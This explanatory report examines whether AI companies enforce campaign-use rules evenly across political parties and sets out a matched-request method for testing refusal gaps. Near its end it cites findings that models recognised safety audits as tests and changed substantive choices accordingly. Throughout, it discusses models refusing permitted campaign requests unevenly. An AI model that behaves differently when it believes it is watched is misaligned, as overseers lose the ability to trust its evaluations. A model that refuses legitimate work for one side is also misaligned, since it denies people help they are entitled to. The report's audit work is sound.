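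Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* quotes two law professors who thought the companies had a strong legal position. They relied on NRA v. Vullo (2024), in which the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. But one of them, Evelyn Douek, warned that "the formal rule doesn't matter" if companies have political reasons to appease officials. The article's author discloses that his partner works at Anthropic.

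Pressure has also come from both parties together. In May, Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, sent a letter to seven technology executives (Office of Rep. Lawler, 2026). They asked about training data, audits of answers about candidates, and how quickly companies correct errors, and gave the companies 30 days to reply. None of their six questions covered how companies enforce their rules against campaigns, so a company could have answered them all in full without revealing whether it banned one party's campaigns more often.

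Federal purchasing rules are also about models' answers. President Trump's July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these requirements into their contracts. The rules give companies that sell to the government another reason not to anger the administration, though they don't cover how a company treats campaigns that use its commercial products.

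None of this shows that a company has gone easier on the president's party. If government pressure affects penalties, the effect should favor the party in power and reverse when the other party wins. A company could check for this by comparing its penalties by party before and after a change of government, or before and after it receives a threatening letter.

### What the law allows

American law generally lets private companies set these rules and apply them as they choose. The First Amendment restricts governments, so Cole can't use it to make OpenAI restore an account. The amendment can also protect the company. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could moderate posts. The majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that a state may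 not interfere to get the balance of views it prefers. An AI company would probably make the same argument against a law requiring it to serve both parties' campaigns equally.

That argument might not succeed. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered, so it didn't finally decide whether either law was constitutional. Justice Alito argued that the majority's discussion of social media feeds wasn't binding. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, questioned whether a platform's moderation is still the owner's expression if an AI system decides what counts as hateful.

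The case also concerned feeds of posts, not a business customer's access to a writing tool. When a model declines to write an attack ad, the company can argue that it is choosing what to say. That argument is weaker when the company closes a campaign's account for sending too many honest emails, which looks more like an ordinary refusal of service.

Washington, D.C., where many political consultants work, prohibits businesses that serve the public from discriminating by political affiliation, though it's unclear whether this covers a chatbot account. A company that publicly promised to enforce its rules evenly while knowingly favoring one party might also be liable under ordinary consumer protection law. That claim would be much stronger than Bailey's, because a court could check the promise against the company's own records.

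## The evidence of uneven enforcement so far

Public evidence clearly shows that AI companies enforce their election rules inconsistently, but it is much weaker on whether they favor a party. Most tests recorded only whether a chatbot answered, and few included the same request for both sides. The evidence of party differences consists of a few incidents and two academic studies, neither of which tested requests for ordinary campaign messages.

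### Tests of ChatGPT from 2023 to 2026

The Washington Post's 2026 tests are the most relevant because its reporters asked for things a real campaign would want. According to excerpts on Slashdot, in late July and early August they asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers, on behalf of a female veteran running for office, and it wrote several. In early September it declined the same prompt because the messages were "specifically targeted at a demographic group such as moms".

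ChatGPT should have refused the first request, since OpenAI prohibits tailored campaign messages. OpenAI may have improved its safeguards before the second. That would be progress, but campaigns that asked in July would still have texts that campaigns asking in September couldn't get. Or ChatGPT may give different answers on different days. Someone would have had to repeat the prompt many times in both periods to tell these explanations apart.

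The refusal came with an offer to help with "general campaign fundraising language", which may have been bad advice. OpenAI lists campaign emails and texts among its examples of prohibited uses and doesn't limit them to messages for a particular group. A campaign that accepted the offer and sent the result to its whole contact list could have broken the rule.

In the Post's other test, ChatGPT wrote a fundraising email for a specific candidate, then refused the same prompt later that day. This is better evidence of inconsistency because OpenAI is less likely to have changed its safeguards within a few hours. OpenAI's rule is unclear about whether a single email counts as scaled messaging, but one of the two answers was a mistake either way.

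Slashdot's excerpts don't include either candidate's party or any comparison between parties. The results therefore show that ChatGPT was inconsistent, but not whether party made a difference. They also don't show how OpenAI enforced its rules in the last days of the race, because the election war room that Parks described opened almost two months later.

In August 2023, five months after OpenAI banned targeted campaign materials, the Post tested ChatGPT with prompts for both parties. Engadget quotes two of them, one asking for a message encouraging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Trump and the other for a case to convince a city dweller in their 20s to vote for Biden. ChatGPT wrote both. This is slight evidence that the failure to enforce the rule didn't depend on party. The prompts also targeted different audiences, so if ChatGPT had refused only one, the reason might not have been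 the candidate.

Kim Malfacini, who worked on product policy at OpenAI, told the Post that the company wanted to avoid blocking useful material, such as disease-prevention campaigns or small-business marketing. OpenAI had said in April 2023 that it was developing a classifier to flag requests for large volumes of election text. Even a good classifier could have missed the Post's prompts, since each asked for a single message.

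In January 2024, Jesse McCrosky, a researcher working with the Mozilla Foundation, used an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription to write campaign ads personalized for several types of voter. It took about five minutes and no special tricks. McCrosky concluded that OpenAI probably hadn't trained or instructed the model to refuse such requests. That seems likely, although a single session can't rule out a safeguard that usually works.

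McCrosky ran the experiment on January 15, the day OpenAI published its plans for the year's elections. Four days later, OpenAI suspended the developer of Dean.Bot. OpenAI was evidently willing to punish a widely reported product while any subscriber could produce prohibited ads. But Dean.Bot was talking to real voters while Mozilla was running an experiment, so the two cases don't show unequal treatment of the same conduct.

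OpenAI also left political chatbots that users had built inside ChatGPT running for weeks before the 2024 election, according to The Decoder, an online magazine about AI. Some of the chatbots wrote social media posts in Donald Trump's style. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's repeated questions about how it moderated them. Some may have been parodies, so leaving them up doesn't prove that OpenAI ignored violations. It also doesn't show that OpenAI favored Republicans, because we don't know how it treated similar chatbots supporting Democrats.

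OpenAI changed its campaign rules several times between 2023 and 2026, but in all three tests ChatGPT wrote targeted campaign messages that the rules at the time prohibited.

### Differences between chatbots and languages

Other researchers have measured inconsistency on a larger scale, though mostly in a different restriction, the filters that Microsoft and Google added in 2024 that stopped their chatbots from answering questions about elections. The companies added them after AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that audits algorithms, and the Dutch news program Nieuwsuur found chatbots recommending disinformation as a campaign strategy. The European Commission had also asked Microsoft for information about its chatbot, Copilot.

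These filters work separately from the model. They estimate how risky a conversation is and, above some threshold, replace the answer with a stock message. In their July 2024 report *Chatbots*, Romano, Stanusch and colleagues measured how often this happened. Google's Gemini blocked 98% of the election prompts, and Copilot blocked about half of them. The web version of ChatGPT had no additional election filter.

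How often Copilot blocked prompts depended heavily on language. When the researchers asked about the European Parliament elections, it blocked 90% of prompts in English, 80% in Polish and 72% in French, but only 28% in German. The rates for Dutch, Greek, Romanian and Swedish were also below 30%.

A later chapter by Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, covers ten languages and the European and American elections. The researchers changed one element of a prompt at a time, such as replacing "EU election" with "US election", and submitted each version several times because chatbots' answers vary. They again found major inconsistencies between languages and cited them as a reason for coherent regulation and scrutiny.

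A high blocking rate isn't necessarily good, because a filter that blocks nearly every election question also blocks questions about how to vote. The gap between languages is what matters for even enforcement. If a company's ban on campaign messages had a similar gap, a bilingual campaign could request 50 fundraising emails in German and translate them into English. The gap would also favor a party whose campaigns write more often in the loosely filtered languages, even if party played no part in the filtering.

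Models can be more restrictive in other languages than in English. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of how models respond to questions about political figures, found that Claude and GPT models refused more often in Chinese, while several others refused at similar rates in every language. A safeguard that works in English may therefore be too strict in another language rather than too weak.

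Romano and colleagues found that Google hadn't applied the election safeguards in Gemini's web version to its developer interface. A campaign with a programmer could therefore avoid a block that stopped a volunteer using the website. This gap would favor a party whose campaigns employ more programmers.

AI Forensics tested OpenAI again after the company added search to ChatGPT just before the 2024 presidential election. Its report, *Searching for Moderation* (2024), says that ChatGPT handled election content much less consistently than Copilot or Gemini. AI Forensics also complained that researchers couldn't get the usage data they needed to check OpenAI's claims about preventing misuse.

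The companies have since replaced the models in these studies, so the 2024 percentages shouldn't be taken as current. The studies still show how large a gap can go unnoticed when a company tests mainly in one language or through one product.

### What campaigns' payments show

Campaigns were using ChatGPT while OpenAI enforced its rules this unevenly. Reports of payments to OpenAI came from 39 congressional candidates and around 30 PACs and parties. The Republican National Committee spent the most, roughly $9,700, which would pay for about 40 people for a year at $20 a month each. That looks more like office use than a huge messaging operation, but spending is a poor guide to how many messages a group produces, since one subscriber can draft hundreds of emails.

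These payments understate how much campaigns use AI, partly because many campaigns get it through vendors. OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) describes companies whose AI agents text with voters. One of them, Convos, worked with ten political campaigns in 2025 and had reached roughly 50 by July 2026. That is more than the Post's count of candidates, though some of Convos's clients may be running for state or local office. Another, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held at least 20,000 conversations.

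A campaign that hires one of these vendors reports paying the vendor, regardless of which company's model the vendor uses. If the vendor uses an OpenAI model, an agent that talks to voters about a candidate probably breaks OpenAI's ban on public campaign chatbots, but the campaign's filing would not show this.

Campaigns also have a reason to hide their use of AI, because studies have found that voters trust a message less when they know AI wrote it. Consultants told the Post they expected campaigns to leave more AI-generated ads to super PACs as Election Day approached, the way they already do with negative ads.

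The payments don't prove violations, since OpenAI permits much campaign work. The two candidates who listed advertising as the purpose came closest to admitting one, but a treasurer might write "advertising" for a subscription that staff used only to analyze an ad budget. Another candidate disclosed using AI to draft and personalize messages or create synthetic media but didn't name the software, and whether that use broke a rule depends on which company made it.

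The Republican committee's top place on the list is also weak evidence that Republicans use AI more, because a Democratic committee could spend more through a consultant or buy from another AI company. Experts quoted by OPB thought Republicans were adopting the technology faster. If they are right, Republicans will run into more refusals and warnings even if the companies treat both parties identically. A count of complaints by party would therefore be little evidence of uneven enforcement without an estimate of how much each party uses the tools.

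### Studies that found differences between sides

Two studies found models refusing one side more than the other, but in opposite political directions.

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) examined how models respond to requests for election disinformation, including false claims about members of Parliament. Three older models, Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro, refused a significant number of prompts. They often differed in which subjects they refused, but all three were much more likely to refuse when asked to write as a right-wing person than as a left-wing one.

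The models should have refused these requests, so their error was helping the left-wing personas too often. A similar pattern in a current model would matter a great deal for a rule like Anthropic's, which prohibits deception, because the model would help one side deceive more often than the other. But the study doesn't show that these models would refuse an honest fundraising email from a conservative. The models may have associated the right-wing persona with more inflammatory content, which an ordinary campaign email wouldn't contain.

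The second study, *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), asked models to predict how favorably the public viewed the 2024 presidential candidates. Claude 3 Haiku gave usable figures for Donald Trump but not for Kamala Harris, often referring the researchers to authoritative, nonpartisan sources when asked about her. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro didn't give usable figures for either candidate.

The researchers suspected that the companies had deliberately built in safeguards against misleading election predictions. That could explain why a model would decline such questions, but not why it would decline them only for Harris. The timing of her candidacy, rather than her party, may explain the difference. Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku in March 2024, four months before Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, so the model had probably seen much less polling about a Harris campaign.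 The result is also weak evidence about how a campaign rule is enforced, because a question about polling isn't a request for campaign material.

### WinRed's links

The incident most directly tied to campaign fundraising came in March 2026, when ChatGPT warned users that links to WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, might be unsafe. Users who tried links to ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart, got no such warning. A safety warning may well stop someone from donating, so even a brief error could cost candidates money.

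OpenAI said that ChatGPT showed the warning for links missing from its search index, the stored list of web pages its search feature uses. It said both platforms had such links. *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, instead states that ChatGPT didn't flag similar ActBlue links. But an AI system wrote the entry's summary from news coverage, so it is weak evidence against OpenAI's account.

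Both descriptions could be true. If the people who compared the platforms happened to choose ActBlue links that were in the index, they would have seen warnings only for WinRed, even though other ActBlue links would have triggered warnings too.

The two explanations predict different results for two of the four kinds of link:

| Link | If a missing index entry causes the warning | If the WinRed name causes it |
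|---|---|---|
| WinRed, in the index | No warning | Warning |
| WinRed, not in the index | Warning | Warning |
| ActBlue, in the index | No warning | No warning |
| ActBlue, not in the index | Warning | No warning |

OpenAI could confirm its explanation by publishing a sample of links from both platforms, showing whether each was in the index at the time and whether ChatGPT warned about it. The most informative cases would be ActBlue links that weren't in the index. If ChatGPT flagged those as often as WinRed links that weren't in the index, OpenAI's explanation would be very convincing. New tests wouldn't settle the question, because OpenAI may have changed both the index and the warning since March.

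Confirming that missing index entries caused the warnings wouldn't show that both parties were affected equally. Suppose the index lacked 40% of WinRed's donation pages and 10% of ActBlue's. Republican donors would then have seen warnings four times as often even though the software applied the same test to every link, which would be partisan disparate impact without disparate treatment. OpenAI would need to publish the share of pages missing for each platform, because the gap could be very large even if both had some missing.

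The warning ChatGPT showed for WinRed links was a security feature and didn't enforce OpenAI's campaign rules. It's still relevant because campaigns depend on these links, and because a similar error in a classifier for prohibited campaign use would be much harder for outsiders to notice. Anyone could paste a WinRed link into ChatGPT and see the warning, but a campaign can't see whether a classifier has flagged its account.

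### Alexa's answers about Harris and Trump

In September 2024, videos spread online of people asking Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, why they should vote for each presidential candidate. Alexa gave reasons to vote for Harris, but when asked about Trump, it replied that it couldn't promote a particular candidate. Amazon called this an error and said it had fixed it quickly.

According to press accounts of a briefing, Amazon told House Judiciary Committee staff that its employees had written fixed replies to certain political questions, which overrode Alexa's normal answers. Amazon said they had written replies for questions about Trump and Biden, but hadn't yet added one for Harris because few users had asked about her. She had become the Democratic candidate only that summer, after Biden withdrew.

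This explanation is plausible, and someone could have tested it at the time. If it was correct, Alexa would have declined to give reasons to vote for Biden, as it did for Trump, but given them for other candidates whom Amazon hadn't listed. A dated record of the overrides would also support Amazon's account if it showed that employees added Biden and Trump together.

If Amazon's account is right, Alexa treated Trump differently because Amazon's list was out of date, not because he was a Republican, though the effect on voters who asked was the same. An AI company could easily make the same mistake when enforcing a campaign rule. If its classifier recognizes campaigns partly from a list of candidates' names, a candidate who enters late will escape scrutiny that established opponents face. The company can avoid this by updating the list whenever a party replaces its candidate and testing the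 classifier with every name on the ballot.

Alexa is also an imperfect comparison because the people in the videos were asking as voters. Amazon was restricting what its own assistant said about candidates, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules restrict what campaigns may produce. The incident shows that a safeguard meant to be neutral can apply to only one major candidate, but it doesn't show that any campaign lost access to a tool.

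### Why viral incidents are a biased sample

The WinRed and Alexa incidents both hurt Republicans. If such errors were equally likely to hurt either party, two independent errors would both hurt Republicans a quarter of the time, so the pattern is weak evidence of bias even before considering how the incidents became public. The complaint about GIPPR also came from conservatives.

People find more of the errors they look for. Fox News has covered conservatives' complaints about left-wing bias in chatbots, including watchdogs' concerns that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have close ties to the Democratic Party. OpenAI's president has also given heavily to a super PAC that supports Trump. People with these concerns have good reason to test chatbots, and some of what they find may be real bias. But if more Republicans than Democrats test them, more of the published errors will be ones that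 hurt Republicans.

Suppose a chatbot randomly refuses 10% of permitted campaign requests, regardless of party. Two thousand Republicans and 200 Democrats each make one request for their own candidate and one for the opponent. In about 9% of each group, the chatbot will refuse the request for the person's own candidate and fulfill the one for the opponent. If all of these people post screenshots, the public will see about 180 apparent cases of bias against Republicans and 18 against Democrats, even though the chatbot has no partisan bias.

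People who hope to expose bias against their own party will rarely post a pair of identical answers, which isn't news, or an error in their party's favor, which doesn't help their case. Journalists then choose the most striking examples, which tend to involve presidential candidates or national fundraising platforms. A false warning about a state legislator's donation page could last for months without anyone reporting it.

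Account penalties are even less likely to become public. A suspended campaign that complains has to admit that it was using AI, and perhaps that it was breaking the rules. It also can't show how the company treated its opponent. Viral incidents therefore mostly involve visible answers and warnings, while the decisions that could harm a campaign most are known only to the company and the account holder.

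An incident can still prove that a particular failure is possible, and the company's explanation can reveal a cause worth checking elsewhere, such as gaps in an index or an outdated list of names. But incidents alone can't show how often a failure happens or which party it affects more. That would require knowing how many campaigns from each party used the product, how many broke the rules and what happened to each. No public dataset links penalties to party, so the available evidence can neither establish nor rule out that a company has punished one party's campaigns more harshly.

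## Testing from outside with matched requests

Outsiders can test what a company's model refuses, even though they can't see whom the company penalizes. Anyone with an account can send matched requests, which are identical except for the party, candidate or side they serve, and count how often the model refuses each version. Researchers have long tested employers for discrimination in a similar way, by sending job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Because matched requests differ only in whom they serve, a consistent gap in refusals is direct evidence of unequal treatment.

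### A procedure for outsiders

1. Choose one rule and save its exact wording and date.
2. Write some requests that the rule clearly permits and some that it clearly prohibits. A model can favor a party by refusing the other side's legitimate work or by helping its own side break the rule, so the test needs both kinds.
3. Make a matched version of each request for each party.
4. Send every version many times, each time in a new session with memory and personalization switched off. Alternate between the parties, so that any change to the model during the test affects both equally.
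5. Remove names and parties from the answers, then have graders classify them.
6. Run the analysis chosen before the test began.
7. Publish the requests, the answers, the dates, the model versions and the settings.

Testers often get the second step wrong. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) found that some prompts meant to break OpenAI's earlier campaign rule didn't clearly break it. One prompt asked for campaign materials suited to various demographic groups but left out the word "political", and Meta's Llama 3 model treated it as a marketing question. Another asked for policy proposals for a candidate, which the rule didn't prohibit, so a tester who counted a helpful answer as a failure would be wrong.

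To test OpenAI's current rule, testers could request a candidate's speech, which the rule permits, and 50 versions of a fundraising text, which it prohibits. The rule is unclear about a single fundraising email, so testers can't use that request to check whether the model follows the rule. They can still use it to check whether the model treats the parties equally, since the right answer should be the same for both.

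### Building fair pairs

The simplest way to make a pair is to swap the names of two real candidates, but they will differ in more than party. A model's training data contains far more about a former president than about a first-term governor, including more scandals, and the company may have added safeguards for the most famous names. If the model refuses only the former president's request, the cause could be fame, controversy or party. A tester can reduce this problem by using many candidates on each side, matched by office and news coverage.

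Invented candidates such as Reed and Cole have no political record that could affect the result. The names might still carry different associations, so each name should appear with each party in half of the pairs. However, a safeguard that relies on a list of real candidates won't respond to Reed, and a model with web search may notice that no such candidate exists. Testing with both real and invented candidates helps locate the cause of a gap. If the gap appears only with the real ones, the party label alone probably isn't responsible.

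Policies are the hardest part to match because opposing positions may not have equal factual support. The table shows a good pair and a flawed one.

| Pair | Reed, Republican | Cole, Democrat |
|---|---|---|
| Good | A two-minute speech thanking volunteers and opposing a carbon tax because it would raise fuel bills | A two-minute speech thanking volunteers and supporting a carbon tax because it would cut emissions |
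| Flawed | A two-minute speech saying that climate change is a hoax | A two-minute speech saying that climate change is real |

In the good pair, both speeches take a position an honest person could defend, and both give a plausible reason. In the flawed pair, Reed's speech makes a false claim and Cole's makes a true one, so a model that refused only Reed's might be correctly applying a rule against misinformation. A tester could bias the comparison the other way by having Cole falsely claim that Reed had voted to abolish Social Security.

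Some campaign messages contain false claims, and a test of Anthropic's rule against deception has to include them. The tester could ask people from both parties to rate how clearly false each claim is, and pair claims with similar ratings. Or the tester could use the same false claim, such as a wrong election date, in the requests for both candidates.

### Why one try isn't enough

Random refusals can look like bias when the tester sends only one request for each candidate, so the tester has to repeat each request. A model that randomly refuses half the time would usually refuse between 6 and 14 of 20 requests for each candidate. It would be very unlikely to refuse 17 for Reed and 4 for Cole.

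Sending the same few requests many times doesn't replace writing many different ones. A tester who writes ten requests and sends each version 20 times has 200 pairs of answers, but one oddly worded request could supply nearly all the disagreements. The tester would then have learned mostly about that request rather than how the model treats the parties.

The analysis should therefore keep all the answers to a request together. One way is to calculate the gap in refusal rates for each request and check whether the gaps mostly favor one party. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of refusals by nationality, estimated its margins of error by repeatedly resampling whole prompts along with all their answers. This gives wider, more accurate margins than treating every answer as independent.

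The tester also has to record how each request reached the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about capability tests of Claude Fable 5, reports that when a safeguard flagged a prompt in Anthropic's own apps, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The developer interface returned a refusal when a prompt was flagged. The coding app recorded the switch only in a separate log, so an evaluator who read just the answers could have credited them to the wrong model.

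### Grading without seeing the party

Removing names and parties has the same weakness here as in a company's own reviews, since slogans and policies can still reveal the side. The definition of a refusal can also greatly change the result. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested models on biology questions, counted refusals in 30.2% of trials under a strict definition and 47.3% when it included partial answers and unresponsive ones. A campaign test could easily have the same problem, since a model might write Cole's full speech but give Reed only an outline and a paragraph about the dangers of political rhetoric.

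*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) counted full refusals, partial refusals and full answers separately. A campaign test should do the same and report whether the gap between the parties remains both when partial refusals count as refusals and when they don't.

AI can grade thousands of answers, but testers should compare its grades with those given by people and by another company's model. Software that screens for refusals also makes mistakes. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, a filter flagged 67 responses, and a manual check confirmed 63 as refusals.

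### Testing whether the gap is real

Imagine that a tester writes 200 different pairs of permitted requests and compares the first answer to each version. The results are as follows:

| | Answered for Democrats | Refused for Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| **Answered for Republicans** | 156 | 6 |
| **Refused for Republicans** | 18 | 20 |

The model refused 38 Republican requests (19%) and 26 Democratic ones (13%). McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the 24 pairs in which the two versions got different responses, because the other 176 don't favor either party. If party made no difference, the refused request in each of those 24 pairs would be equally likely to be Republican or Democratic.

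The question is then how often 24 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 6. The chance of six or fewer heads is the number of ways to get that result divided by the number of possible sequences:

190,051 / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.0113

A split that favored Republicans by the same margin would have been just as surprising, so the tester doubles the one-sided probability to get an exact two-sided p-value of about 0.023. If party made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 44 tests. The probability that the model is unbiased is a different number, because it also depends on how plausible bias was before the test.

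Pairing makes the test more sensitive here because some requests are more likely to be refused whichever party they serve, and comparing matched versions removes that variation. If the tester treated the requests as two unrelated groups of 200, a standard test would give a p-value of about 0.10, which most researchers wouldn't consider strong evidence.

The tester should report the size of the gap as well as the p-value. Here the gap is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 11 points. A 1-point gap would be a minor nuisance for a campaign, while an 11-point gap could seriously slow its work, and the data are consistent with either. Reporting only that disagreements went against Republicans three times as often would be accurate but misleading, since the model treated both parties the same in 88% of pairs.

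A test that finds "no significant difference" may also have been too small to detect one. If a model's true refusal rates were 10% for one party's requests and 5% for the other's, and its answers varied independently, a test of 200 pairs would miss the gap more than half the time. The tester would need about 440 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a gap in models that rarely refuse takes even more pairs. In Anthropic's latest runs of its 600-request compliance test, no model refused more than two of the 300 legitimate requests, so there were almost no refusals to compare by party.

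### False alarms from many tests

A tester who tries ten models on five topics has 50 chances to find a gap. If none of the models is biased and the tester accepts any p-value below 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 92%. A chance result could easily become a headline about the one model that refused Republicans on immigration.

The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. With 50 tests, each would need a p-value below 0.001. The 18 to 6 split would fail, and 24 disagreements would have to split at least 21 to 3. This correction prevents most false alarms but will miss some real gaps. It is usually better to name one main comparison in advance and treat any other gap as a lead to follow up with new requests.

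A single combined number can hide gaps on individual topics. A model might refuse Republican requests more often on immigration and Democratic requests more often on abortion, and the two gaps could cancel out. The tester should choose a few topics in advance, report the result for each, and correct for multiple comparisons.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It*, published in October 2026, describes a small test that sent 36 matched pairs of requests to four models. In repeat trials, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined the Republican version of a "neighbor email" 7 times out of 10 and the Democratic version once. AI runs the site, so the test deserves less trust than a study by named researchers.

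For a pair chosen in advance, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in 50. But if someone repeated all 36 pairs this way with an unbiased model, the chance of at least one such gap could be as high as about 50%. The result is a good reason to test GPT-6 Luna with a few hundred new campaign requests, but it isn't enough to conclude that the model favors Democrats.

### What the companies' own tests measure

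AI companies run similar tests, but these mostly measure the quality of political answers, not the enforcement of campaign rules. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes its "Paired Prompts" method, in which the company asks a model for help with the same contested topic from two opposing perspectives, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. An AI grader then checks whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also records refusals and whether the model acknowledges opposing views.

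The test has 1,350 pairs of requests across 150 topics, including requests for essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Anthropic published the dataset and grading instructions, so outsiders can rerun it. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

Some later Claude models have scored higher than Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, which scored 95% and 96% in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without Anthropic's usual instructions to the model, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The Stochastic Parrot reports that the newer Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 scored 99% in October, but it found neither the number of pairs tested nor a margin of error for that run.

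A high score doesn't show which side the remaining failures hurt. If the score is the share of pairs that passed, 98.3% means that about 23 pairs failed. Those failures could be split almost evenly, or all 23 could involve weaker help for conservatives. Even a split of 17 to 6 would be hard to attribute to chance. Anthropic could publish how many failures hurt each side, and an outsider can count them by running the public dataset.

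The improvement in Mythos 5.1's even-handedness came from requests for funny stories with a political message and requests to convince the user of a position. The second kind of request is fairly close to campaign writing, but the results don't show whether the model would write Reed's fundraising email as readily as Cole's.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them only acknowledged that the issue was complex and didn't do the task. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. This disagreement affects refusal counts, because a campaign that asks for a speech and gets only a paragraph about complexity has been refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement in a similar test with human graders. This suggests that the model graders are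 consistent, but they could still share a mistake.

Anthropic's models might also refuse campaign requests because of their character training, not the company's campaign rule. Anthropic's post lists traits on which it had trained models since early 2024, including not producing rhetoric that could "be used for political ads or propaganda". If newer models still have that trait, they might decline honest campaign writing that the current policy permits. A matched test could show whether they do so equally for both parties.

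OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. For each topic, OpenAI wrote five versions that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. An AI grader scored each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 is best, on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- giving the model's own political opinions
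- covering one side more than another
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones, and refusals were rare. Strongly worded liberal questions made the models less objective than strongly worded conservative ones did. But OpenAI's questions aren't matched requests. One charged liberal question accuses the country of "racist border militarization", while its conservative counterpart asks why the military isn't securing the border. The two differ in content and tone as well as slant, so the wording may explain some of the difference in objectivity.

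OpenAI's test is also a poor guide to campaign enforcement because it counts only refusals that lack a valid justification under the Model Spec, the company's published guide to how its models should behave. If ChatGPT declined to write bulk texts for Cole, the grader might mark that refusal as justified without having the response in which ChatGPT wrote the same texts for Reed.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses in real use showed signs of political bias. Most conversations are not about politics, so this figure is very weak evidence of how ChatGPT treats campaigns.

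### Academic studies of refusals

Independent researchers have run similar tests and got different scores. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored Opus 4.7 at 90% for even-handedness, five points below Anthropic's own figure. It gave Grok 4.3 only 53%, although Grok 4 had scored 96% in Anthropic's test. The two Grok results came from different versions, prompts and settings, so neither disproves the other. But a campaign shouldn't choose a model based on one published score. *Polistemics* (2026), an evaluation of AI as a source of political information, notes that no standardized audit exists.

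In the same study, training a model to respond consistently to opposing requests reduced both problems, raising its even-handedness from 82% to 98% and cutting its refusals from 4% to zero. A company that found a partisan gap in campaign refusals could plausibly use such training to fix it, but would have to make sure the model still refused what the company's rules prohibit.

Some studies vary the user's identity rather than whom the request helps. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models the same political questions with invented biographies of the person asking. Llama 4 Scout refused 4.4 times as often when the biography suggested a conservative (13.5% versus 3.1%). This fits the earlier disinformation study, in which three older models refused more often when asked to write as a right-wing person. Together, these results make higher refusal rates for conservatives plausible enough to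 test for, at least in Meta's models. They don't show that the gap exists in campaign work, where a consultant may give no biography.

These results also suggest that a tester could send Reed's and Cole's requests twice each, once from an account with no history and once after telling the model that the user is a Republican staffer. A gap that appears only in the second case would come from the user's identity, not the candidate's party.

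Researchers can also miss a refusal gap if they discard refusals before comparing responses. *Refusal Is Not Scored* reports that Llama 3.1 refused in 58 of 60 responses to prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. Discarding those refusals would leave only two answers about North Koreans to compare with 27 about Americans, and would remove the clearest difference between the groups.

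Counting a refusal as a neutral answer creates a similar problem. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) treated refusals as missing answers in its main results, then repeated the analysis with each refusal scored at the midpoint of its scale. The midpoint makes some sense when a voter asks for an opinion and gets both sides, but not when a campaign asks for an email and gets nothing. Tests of campaign rules should therefore analyze refusals separately and compare the quality of answers only afterward.

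### What an outside test can't show

Matched requests test only refusals, which are one step in enforcement. If ChatGPT wrote every text that Reed and Cole requested and OpenAI then closed only Cole's account, the test would find no difference. Testers also can't tell from matched requests how many real campaigns a gap in refusals affects, because they chose the requests themselves and campaigns may ask for different things.

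Test results go out of date quickly. Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and another for Opus 5.5 three weeks later. A tester who spent a month on Fable 5.1 would have published results for a model that many customers had already replaced. Publishing the requests lets others repeat the test on each new model. But companies may train on published requests, deliberately or not, so the tester should keep some unpublished for the next round.

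A model might also detect that it is being tested. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that in 43% of safety audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and 36% for Opus 5.5, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. The post criticizes Anthropic for not estimating how much this changes the model's behavior. If a model behaves more fairly when it treats a request as a test, matched requests will underestimate the gap that real campaigns face. Realistic requests, with the typos and background details that busy staff include, should reduce this problem.

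### Protecting good-faith testers

Testers can break the rules they are testing. On a literal reading of OpenAI's ban on scaled messaging, a tester who gets ChatGPT to write 50 tailored fundraising texts violates the ban even if nobody receives them. The test may also look like a real influence operation, because one person is requesting hundreds of similar political messages for both sides.

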